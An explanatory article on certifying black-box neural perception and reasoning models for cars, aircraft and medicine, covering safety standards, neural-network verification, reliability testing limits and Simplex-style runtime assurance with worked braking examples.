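# Safety guardrails for black-box perception and reasoning models in critical decisions

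## What is a black-box model, and how are safety-critical functions normally verified?

A black-box model is a machine-learning model whose individual outputs nobody can trace to rules that a person could check. Most large neural networks are black boxes in this sense, including many whose makers publish everything about them, even the weights, which are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Someone with all the weights may still be unable to say why the model classified one dark shape as a truck and another as a shadow. People now use such models to steer cars, guide some aircraft functions and advise doctors. Engineers in those fields have long-established methods for showing that a program is safe enough to trust with lives, but these methods rely on somebody having written the program line by line to meet a stated requirement.

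A perception model turns sensor data or images into statements about the world, such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead". A reasoning model then interprets the situation and proposes a plan, decision or action. It is a language model or a related model that also takes in images (a vision-language model) and may output movements too (a vision-language-action model). If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a truck that has broken down in its lane, the perception model, a neural network that processes the camera images, could wrongly report an empty lane. Even if it reported the truck correctly, the reasoning model could still propose holding speed because it predicted that the truck was about to pull away.

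A guardrail is anything outside the model that limits what its outputs can cause. In the car, engineers might add a radar that measures the distance to solid objects and raises an alarm when it detects one where the camera network detects none. The radar acts as a monitor, a component that watches inputs, outputs or system state during operation and signals when they violate a set condition. The alarm alone can't prevent a collision, so the car also needs a fallback, which is the action, controller or person that takes over when the system stops relying on the model. Here the fallback could be automatic emergency braking or, if the alarm comes early enough, a human driver.

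### How engineers verify ordinary safety-critical software

Suppose the car has no neural network and its emergency brake is a conventional program. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, describe the process car makers follow under ISO 26262, the industry's standard for hazards caused by malfunctions. It begins with a hazard analysis, in which the team lists events or states that could lead to a crash, such as "the car approaches a stationary vehicle and does not brake", and rates the risk of each. For each hazard, the team writes a safety goal, then refines it into functional requirements, technical requirements and finally hardware and software requirements.

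The lowest level of that ladder is a rule a programmer can code, such as applying full braking if an obstacle is in the lane and the gap is shorter than the stopping distance. With a half-second delay and brakes that slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, the stopping distance at 30 metres per second is 30 × 0.5 + 30² / (2 × 6), or 90 metres. A tester can check all of this on a track, provided that something else reliably detects whether an obstacle is in the lane.

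The next step is tracing, and aviation has the strictest version in DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. At its top level, every system requirement must lead forward through software requirements to code and tests, and every piece of code must lead back to a requirement (Zietsman, 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*). Code without a requirement counts against the applicant even if it works correctly. The purpose is to show that the software implements its requirements "and nothing else" (Cofer, 2020, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*). This matters because an unexplained branch in the braking program could do nothing for ten years and then release the brakes.

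Structural coverage checks for such surprises. Testers write tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code they reached. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) sets out the grades of coverage used in aviation, which the braking rule can illustrate. A programmer might type "or" where the requirement has "and".

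- Statement coverage needs every statement to run at least once. One test with a truck in the lane at 50 metres does that, the car brakes, and the faulty program passes.
- Decision coverage needs the whole condition to come out both true and false. A second test, with an empty lane and a long gap, achieves this. The faulty program passes again.
- Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, needs evidence that each part of the condition can change the outcome by itself. That forces a test with a truck in the lane 300 metres away. The faulty program brakes when it should not, and the mistake comes to light.

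MC/DC is a compromise that avoids testing every combination of a decision's inputs. A decision with n inputs needs at least n + 1 tests under MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For a decision with 36 inputs, a size found in real avionics code, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests. Testing every combination would take about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second.

The evidence must then pass review by someone other than the person who produced it, with more independence required at more critical levels. In the car industry, the result is a safety case, a documented argument that links the hazards to the requirements and the requirements to the test results.

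The safety assurance that DO-178C provides depends on correct requirements. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the standard's implicit argument that software is acceptably safe and finds two main premises: the high-level software requirements properly refine the system's requirements, and the executable code satisfies them. Safety analysis happens in a separate process for the whole aircraft. If that process produces a bad requirement, software can satisfy DO-178C in full and still be dangerous.

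### Integrity levels and the one-in-a-billion target

Few functions need all of this effort, so the standards require different amounts for different levels of criticality. DO-178C has five levels, set by the worst effect a software malfunction could have on the aircraft. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists 71 objectives at level A (catastrophic), 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. The predecessor standard that Hayhurst and colleagues describe required statement coverage for levels A to C, decision coverage for A and B, and MC/DC only for A.

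ISO 26262 uses Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from ASIL A up to ASIL D, and the label QM for functions where ordinary quality management is enough. As Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* notes, the rating depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. Removing the human driver therefore tends to raise the rating, because there is no driver to control the situation. No official table converts aviation levels into automotive ones.

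IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it for cars. IEC 61508 defines safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. A level applies to a particular safety function, such as shutting a valve when pressure rises too high, and sets a range of tolerable rates of dangerous failure.

Aviation's best-known safety limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains its origin. In the 1960s, British regulators preparing to certify Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed that systems could fail catastrophically in at most a hundred ways and divided that rate equally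 among them, which gave one per billion hours for each. The figure is thus a limit for a single type of failure, and it rests on rough guesses. The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record in service.

Two qualifications to the one-in-a-billion failure rate matter for learned models. First, designers must also ensure that no single failure would be catastrophic, however improbable it is. Applied to the car, that rule would forbid any design in which one missed truck is enough to kill people. Second, nobody measures software against the rate. Hayhurst and colleagues write that the statistical methods which work for physical devices do not apply to software, and the FAA accepts that testing a complex system exhaustively may be impossible. Developers instead follow a process that is more demanding the worse the possible outcome. A level A program therefore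 has a long, independently reviewed record of people looking for mistakes rather than a demonstrated failure rate, and decades of flying suggest that this approach works.

### Where a learned model breaks the process

With the camera network back in the car, the braking program still passes every check, with a clear requirement, traceable code and full MC/DC coverage. But the car hits the truck because the program now relies on the network to tell it whether an obstacle is in the lane, and the network's output was wrong.

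Hazard analysis still works for learned components. Missing a stopped truck is clearly dangerous, and *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) accepts that engineers can write complete high-level requirements for a learned component and trace them to hazards. The difficulty is specifying what the component must do for each possible input. Salay and Czarnecki ask, "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" People carry umbrellas, push bicycles, crouch and wear costumes. Human categories of this kind are hard to define by rules, which is a large part of why engineers turned to learning from examples. Trucks are hardly easier to specify, because the category includes overturned trailers and flatbeds carrying other vehicles.

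Salay and Czarnecki argue, I think rightly, that training images are not a specification, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, while a training set covers only the cases it contains. The set may also include few of the rare situations that matter most for safety, and conditions can change after training. Partial specifications do exist. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* gives the example that if no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, software can discard any "pedestrian" above that height. Such a filter removes false detections, but it can't recover an object the network missed, such as a truck. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) therefore concludes that perception testing is, in general, incomplete.

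Tracing fails more completely. A programmer can point to the line of code that compares the gap with the stopping distance and name the requirement behind it, but nobody can do this for a weight. Training sets all the weights together to reduce the average error over the examples, so no weight is there because of a particular requirement. Zietsman quotes a report from a European project on certifying neural networks, which describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

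Coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but the score means little. The code that runs the network consists mostly of the same multiplications and additions, repeated with different numbers, so a single photograph of an empty road will execute nearly all of it. That test gives nearly full statement coverage but shows nothing about how the network handles trucks, because the behaviour lies in the weights and coverage measures only which code ran. Cofer, who works at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, lists structural coverage among the tools that engineers cannot rely on for learned components.

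Salay and Czarnecki tried to quantify the loss. They judged which of the verification and testing methods in the software part of ISO 26262 would still apply under two conditions, and weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it.

| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
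| Specification exists, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A camera network usually has both problems, so by this count at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply to it. The scores depend on the two authors' judgement of each method. Still, the second row shows how much of verification depends on people reading and understanding the system. Independent review is less effective for the same reason. Any adult knows what a pedestrian looks like and could spot bad logic in a readable classifier, even without a specification, but a reviewer cannot read weights that way.

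After any modification to a certified aircraft, the FAA expects at least an assessment of how it affects the existing safety analysis. With conventional code this task can stay small, because engineers can trace the altered lines to the requirements they serve. Retraining a network can alter every weight. A network that has learned to recognise overturned trailers may have become slightly worse at recognising parked trucks at dusk, and a list of changed lines would not reveal this. Cofer's team demonstrated how far behaviour depends on training data, using a network that estimates the position of the centre line from camera images so that an aircraft can steer while taxiing. They trained it only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, then trained it on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases monitors had to intervene to keep the aircraft safe. The team trained the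 network poorly on purpose, so the demonstration doesn't show how often this would happen in a careful project, but it does show that the choice of training images can determine whether the system is safe.

Reasoning models make most of these problems worse. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that language, vision-language and vision-language-action models undermine the assumptions that a system is explicitly specified, that its execution can be traced and that its correctness can be checked independently. A task such as "propose a sensible plan" often has several acceptable answers and no agreed list of bad ones, whereas "report every truck in the lane" has a right answer in each case. Many of these models also choose their outputs partly at random, so a model that passes a test once may fail it on a second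 run with the same input.

The remaining option is to count errors. A team can measure how often its network misses a truck, but conventional assurance never relied on such counts for software, and counting errors over as many as a billion hours has its own limits. In the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, said it would not accept learned components at the two highest assurance levels for the time being.

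### Verify the model, or something simpler around it

Engineers can keep the traditional aim of verifying the model itself, using new proof techniques, much larger tests or standards written for machine learning. Or they can leave the model unverified and verify a simpler component that stops its mistakes from causing harm. Projects can combine the two approaches, and may have to. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods which found that formal verification, monitoring during operation and architectural limits each meet only some of the objectives.

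The second route is attractive because safety is often a smaller problem than performance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash, so a safety mechanism has to act while stopping is still possible. For the truck, that means braking before the gap shrinks to 90 metres. The mechanism needs the speed, the gap and the strength of the brakes, but no information about routes, comfort or overtaking. Engineers also don't have to verify it again each time somebody retrains the driving model. Hobbs and colleagues add that such a mechanism should increase confidence in a system, not make up for having no confidence at all in the main controller.

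Cofer questions whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the model they guard. The braking rule fits on one line, but finding the truck took a neural network. If the rule gets the gap from the same camera network, it won't trigger braking when the network misses the truck. If it gets the gap from radar, someone has to show that the radar detects stationary trucks without triggering hard braking for every bridge and road sign.

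## Can the model itself be proved or tested safe?

If engineers could prove that the camera network never misses a truck, the car would not need a radar to check it. Computers can now produce proofs about some neural networks in seconds, but it is harder to state what should be proved.

### What a proof about a network covers

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove that, for a given network, every input in a specified region produces an output with a specified property. If the property fails, the verifier may find a counterexample, which is an input whose output lacks the property. On a hard problem, it may run out of time. A proof covers every input in the region, usually far more than anyone could test.

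Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, each of which passes on its input if that input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers handle easily. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying properties of these networks is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

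The solver, also called Reluplex, avoids checking most of the patterns. It temporarily allows mismatches between a unit's input and output and repairs them one by one. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a unit only after that unit has needed five repairs. After it had split on about a tenth of the units, the rest often had only one possible state each.

The test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice came from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which researchers had compressed into 45 networks totalling under 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Earlier testing used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a bad answer between the simulated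 points.

In just under eight hours of computing, the solver Reluplex proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. Proving another property for 41 networks took about 110 hours, and the solver timed out on four more. A third search found a fault in one network, whose advice for a particular input contradicted the original table. The developers planned to retrain that network.

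One property failed on 35 networks, but the developers then decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, so the mistake was in the property. Even the successful proofs cover only the networks' advice. They don't show that aircraft following it will avoid each other, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The table gives results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

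| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 45 networks | 13,000 each | Suitable advice in stated encounters | 139 proved, 47 refuted, of 186 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image | 18 proved of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | Same label after every pixel value moves by up to 1/255 | 123 proved of 200 |
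| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Same label after a tiny camera movement, such as 0.01 mm | 93 proved, 6 refuted, of 100 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same sign after small pixel changes | 0 proved, 36 refuted, of 45 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winning tool had no trouble with the largest network but failed in 77 cases on the transformers, which use the same basic design as language models and have only two or three layers. The most sobering result is for traffic signs. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, and for 36 of them a small change to the picture gives the wrong sign, even though two of the three networks classify more than 95% of German test signs correctly.

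Developers can train a network so that proofs become easier, but this reduces its accuracy. On a standard set of small photographs, ordinary networks classify well above 95% correctly. One network trained for easier proofs classified 84% correctly, and the verifier could guarantee its answer for 66% of the pictures when pixel values changed by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, a network trained the same way classified 57% correctly, with guarantees for 35%.

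The verifiers are programs too, and they have bugs. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner, but the organisers check only counterexamples, so nobody has confirmed the proofs. On other benchmarks, the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, and they marked one of the winner's answers the same way. An AI coding agent wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output its proofs in a form that another program can check, which is the right remedy whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier.

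### A stable answer and a correct one

Most of the image properties in the competition are forms of local robustness. For a photograph x and a small number ε, the network must give the same answer for every image x′ whose pixel values each differ from x's by at most ε. With ε = 1/255, each value can move by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a change nobody would notice.

A proof that a network never misses a pedestrian would have to cover a very different region, made up of every image the camera could record with a pedestrian in view, and nobody knows how to write that region down. If the pedestrian takes one step sideways, thousands of pixel values change by much more than 1/255, so the robustness proof doesn't cover the new image. The definition of robustness also doesn't require the original answer to be right. A network that overlooks a crouching child in one photograph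 could be provably robust because it also overlooks her in every slightly altered version of that photograph.

The competition's object-detection benchmark comes closest to testing the property a carmaker wants. It uses a cut-down version of the detector YOLOv2 on images 52 pixels square, and requires that at least one of the network's boxes still reports the same object after any small change to the image. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases. These proofs are useful because they rule out slight sensor noise making a detection vanish, but they cover only those 66 images.

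*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) notes that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is too ambiguous to formalise, while individual pixels carry no meaning. One way to bridge the gap between goals and pixels is to put an image generator in front of the network being tested. In another benchmark, the generator draws the view of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the network estimates that distance from the picture. The verifier can then check whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. Of 21 such problems, the winner proved 8 and refuted 12. But the proof covers only the pictures that the generator can draw, and someone still has to show that these include what a real camera will see.

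Proofs work much better when the inputs are already physical quantities. In one benchmark of controllers for systems with two to six state variables, such as positions and speeds, the best tools determined in all 12 cases whether the controller satisfies a safety condition throughout a bounded state space. This favours designs like the Simplex architecture, which concentrate the proof effort on a small controller and leave the camera network unproved.

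The position is worse for reasoning models. The competition includes a language test whose sentences include questions put to medical chatbots. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks whether a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives the same verdict for every point in a box around the reworded versions of a sentence. The winner proved 418 of 1,080 cases and refuted the other 662. The proof does not cover the language model, which is the part that has to understand the question. As Zheng and colleagues argue in their agenda for foundation models, even a proved property gives practical assurance only when someone connects it to a requirement of the whole system.

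### How much testing would one in a billion take?

Without a proof, engineers can run the system and count failures. Suppose it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing no failure in n hours is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

To show a rate of at most one failure per billion hours, n must therefore be about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years. A thousand vehicles running the same software day and night would need 342 years. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

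Butler and Finelli made the classic version of this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one unit on test and still 114 years with 10,000 units. They noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten units.

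They also considered fitting a curve to the decline in failures as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolating from it. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years just to find the 23rd bug.

Slow systems are a partial exception. If a program makes only one decision a day and testers can run ten cases a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. However, that test involves roughly 400 million cases, and Butler and Finelli point out that someone must also determine whether each answer is correct. This makes the test impractical for a model that gives a doctor occasional advice, because no hospital has that many cases with agreed answers.

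Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, treating all rates as equally likely, then after n hours without failure the chance of surviving another n hours is only one half. A failure-free record therefore supports only a weak forecast, and only for a period about as long as the record itself. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its strictest safety level but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

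Testing is still useful for targets much weaker than one failure per billion hours. Showing a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which a fleet of 100 cars can collect in about four months of continuous running. Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that 275 million miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that driverless cars kill no more often per mile than American drivers did. A large operator such as Waymo can accumulate mileage on that scale.

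### What earlier evidence can add

The usual reply is that designers already have evidence from analyses, reviews and experience with similar systems, and that Bayesian statistics can combine it with the test record. But the assessor then has to supply a complete prior, a probability for every possible failure rate, and may make it too optimistic without noticing. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini and others developed at City, University of London, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them.

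Say the evidence justifies a confidence θ that the system has no dangerous faults at all. The worst case for the claim "at most one failure per billion hours" is that all the remaining probability sits just above that rate, because a system there would pass long tests almost as easily as a perfect one. After n failure-free hours, confidence in the claim is then

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−n/10⁹))

Setting this to 95% gives the hours required.

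| Confidence before testing that the system is fault-free | Failure-free hours needed | Years for one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.94 billion | 336,000 |
| 80% | 1.56 billion | 178,000 |
| 90% | 0.75 billion | 85,000 |
| 94% | 0.19 billion | 22,000 |

Prior evidence reduces the testing needed, but for this target it has to supply nearly all the confidence. An assessor who starts out 94% confident still needs 22,000 years of testing to reach 95%.

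The method is far more useful for shorter forecasts. If an assessor is 90% confident that a system is fault-free, and it then runs for n hours without failure, the chance of a failure in the next n hours is at most 2.6%, however the other 10% of the probability is spread over possible failure rates. For an assessor with no prior opinion, the figure was 50%. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini apply similar reasoning to driverless cars in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2022), where a small trial justifies a somewhat larger one, and so on. This gives a sound basis for cautious, staged release, provided that operators start small.

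This argument rests on demanding assumptions. Future conditions must resemble past ones, so a record from dry Arizona streets is weak evidence about driving in snow. The system must stay the same, and retraining the network can break the link with the earlier record. People must also notice failures when they happen. The biggest difficulty is justifying the starting confidence. For conventional software, that confidence can come from traceable requirements and readable code, which a learned model lacks. A neural network that misses objects in its test images is not fault-free, so the claim would have to cover the whole system, including whatever catches the network's mistakes. Expert confidence has also often been misplaced. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents "are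 so often wrong".

### Models that people can read

Engineers could also avoid the black box altogether, as Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She recommends inherently interpretable models, such as points scores or short lists of rules, whose reasoning a person can follow directly. Rudin contrasts these with explanations that a second program produces for a black box. Such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, since one that was always right would be equivalent to the original model and make it unnecessary.

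Rudin's best-known example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. A list of three rules, using only age, sex and the number of previous offences, was about as accurate on data from Florida as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that may use more than 130 factors. Rudin argues that simple models often match complex ones when the data come as a table with meaningful columns. When many models fit such data about equally well, a simple one is likely to be among them.

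The strongest safety argument for readable models comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a readable model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia about as accurately as the best black boxes. The model treated asthma as lowering the risk. Asthmatic patients in the data had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, but a system that used this pattern to send them home could have killed them. Doctors could see and remove the error in the readable model, whereas it would have been very hard to find in a neural network.

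The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments whose mechanisms nobody understood, and that careful evidence of accuracy matters more than an explanation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested the effects of readability by asking people to estimate flat prices with a model's help. Participants who saw the workings of a simple model could predict its output better but were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on a human reader to catch errors.

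Images are the main obstacle for cars. Rudin's group has built networks that classify a bird by identifying parts of the picture that resemble parts of training pictures, with accuracy near that of ordinary networks. *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021), by Hoffmann and colleagues, showed that the network's similarity scores can differ from a person's judgment of similarity, and that image compression too slight for people to notice can change those scores.

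Rudin's argument seems right for a risk score based on a dozen hospital measurements, and anyone proposing a black box there should show what it gains. But nobody has a readable model that performs similarly at interpreting camera images of traffic or answering open-ended questions. Even if one existed, it would not supply the missing definition of a pedestrian.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, calls for three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model.

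In the car, the world model would cover braking, road friction, sensor errors and the likely movements of other vehicles, and the specification might cap the probability of a collision. The verifier would check a planned manoeuvre against both before the car carried it out. The reasoning model that proposed the manoeuvre could remain a black box. This addresses the main weakness of pixel-level proofs, because the property being checked is the one people care about.

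Proving a system safe shifts the difficulty to the world model used in the proof. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has rules or measurements precise enough to extend strong guarantees to most of the physical world. Supporters reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, as ranges and probabilities. That is a fair answer, but a model that counts every shadow as a possible truck will allow very few manoeuvres, and leaving out overturned trailers can make the conclusion of a logically flawless proof false.

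The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up the idea in a programme called Safeguarded AI, which it lists as having £59 million of backing. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful systems should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" of this kind. The plan has since changed considerably. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped choosing a team to develop the machine-learning side because it expected ordinary progress in AI to deliver many of the needed abilities.

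In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, its current director, Ammann, adds the political reason that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools that help AI agents write mathematical models and proofs at scale, while people check the specifications and assumptions. The plans also include monitoring during operation to detect when observations no longer fit the world model. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

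Its first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight new projects, worth £22 million, on whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct. Software is a sensible place to begin because a programming language, unlike a street, can have an exact mathematical definition, which already provides much of the world model.

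## How can a verified controller keep an unverified one safe?

A rule that brakes a car before it reaches a parked truck is simple enough to verify, even if the neural network that drives the rest of the time is not. Using such a rule to override the network is an example of runtime assurance, which keeps a system safe during operation by monitoring an unverified component and overriding it when needed.

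The standard design is the Simplex architecture. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1994 proposal for trying out new controllers on safety-critical equipment. The design has an advanced controller, which can be a neural network, that performs well but is unverified. It also has a baseline controller that does less, and may only brake or hold steady, but whose behavior engineers have proved. A decision module, also verified, checks the system's state many times a second and chooses which controller's command to carry out. The standards body ASTM describes a similar arrangement for aircraft in its practice F3269 (2021).

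### The switching rule and why it works

The safe set contains every state that breaks no limit at this moment. For the car, that means any gap above zero. The recoverable set is smaller because it contains only the states from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 10 metres from the truck, is in the safe set but not the recoverable set because it needs 33 metres to stop.

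Confusing the two sets is a common error in applied work, according to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), and a monitor that waits for the edge of the safe set will always act too late. The terminology adds to the confusion. Hobbs and colleagues, for instance, call the larger set the "constraint set" and the smaller one the "safe set".

The decision module accepts a command from the unverified controller only if the system will stay safe until the next check and will still be in a recoverable state then. Otherwise it carries out the baseline controller's command.

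A short induction proves that this works. Suppose the system starts in a recoverable state and is still in one at some later check. If the module accepts the advanced controller's command, the next state is recoverable because the rule requires it. If the module rejects the command, the baseline controller acts instead. That controller can keep the system safe from the current state onwards, so it can also do so from the next state, which is therefore recoverable too. Either way, the system is in a recoverable state at the next check, and the same reasoning applies there. The system therefore never leaves the safe set.

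This argument doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works, so it holds even for one that picks commands at random. *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA, 2024) turns the argument into a formal template that allows black-box components. Engineers who fill in the template correctly for a particular system get its safety proof by construction.

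### A braking example

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards the parked truck. The driving network can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the brakes can slow the car by 6 m/s², and the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds. A module that doesn't read the network's commands has to assume the worst, which is full acceleration until the next check:

- Distance covered before the next check: 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m
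- Speed at the next check: 20 + 2 × 0.1 = 20.2 m/s
- Distance needed to stop from there: 20.2² / (2 × 6) = 34.0 m

The car must therefore brake once the gap falls below about 36 metres. If it brakes exactly there, it stops with 2.7 metres to spare, because the network has not accelerated it first. A module that does read the network's commands could waste less of that distance by refusing only acceleration and letting the network hold its speed until the gap was 35.3 metres.

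The threshold is very sensitive to what the engineers assume. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption changed | Gap at which the car must brake |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0 m |
| The measured speed may be 1 m/s too low | 39.6 m |
| The brakes take 0.5 s to respond | 46.1 m |
| The module checks every 0.5 s | 47.0 m |
| A wet road halves the braking to 3 m/s² | 70.0 m |

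### Checking a backup plan instead of a backup controller

The original Simplex design needs a baseline controller that engineers have proved safe in advance. Standard methods can produce one when the equations of motion are linear, but Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that no direct method exists for nonlinear systems. Their alternative checks each backup plan while the system is running, so neither controller needs a proof.

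1. The advanced controller proposes a command, such as "accelerate".
2. The baseline controller, which may be another neural network, adds a plan for afterwards, such as "then brake fully, and stay stopped".
3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. It accepts the sequence only if the system stays safe throughout and would remain safe if it repeated the last command for ever.
4. If the sequence passes, the module carries out the first command and stores the rest as its new backup plan. If the sequence fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the plan it already has.

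If the system starts with a safe plan, it always has one, so it stays safe even if both controllers are wrong. Mehmood and colleagues also prove a property they call transparency. If the advanced controller never proposes an unrecoverable command, and the baseline controller and decision module never miss a safe plan, the advanced controller stays in control throughout. Transparency matters because a module that rejected every new plan would keep the system safe but be useless.

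The team tested the design on simulated F-16 fighters. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle 70,000 to 90,000 feet across, and the advanced controller sent each one straight towards the opposite side, so all of them would have met in the middle. The baseline controller used the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks that verifiers had analyzed one property at a time. Those networks are mostly tested with two aircraft. The decision module required 1,500 feet of separation at all times, and its first stored plan was for every aircraft to fly clockwise circles indefinitely.

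| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Two aircraft collide | 1,500.5 ft |

With 15 aircraft, the fighters circled the middle as if at a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to. With four aircraft, the networks alone were already safe, but they sent the aircraft on far wider detours than necessary.

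These are single scenarios, and the decision module predicted each flight with the same model that generated it, so its predictions could not be wrong. A real system would also need faster code or more processors. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, while the controllers made a new decision every two seconds.

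When the model is uncertain, the module has to calculate every state the system might reach rather than rely on one simulation. This took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop for seven simple robots with imprecise position and speed measurements. Mehmood and colleagues considered it intractable for large nonlinear systems such as the group of F-16s.

### Handing control back

A Simplex system also needs a rule for when the advanced controller may resume. In the original design, the baseline controller could stay in control indefinitely after a single mistake by the advanced controller. A variant called Neural Simplex returns control to the neural controller once the danger has passed, and retrains it during operation on the situations in which it went wrong. Retraining doesn't invalidate the safety proof, because the proof doesn't depend on the network.

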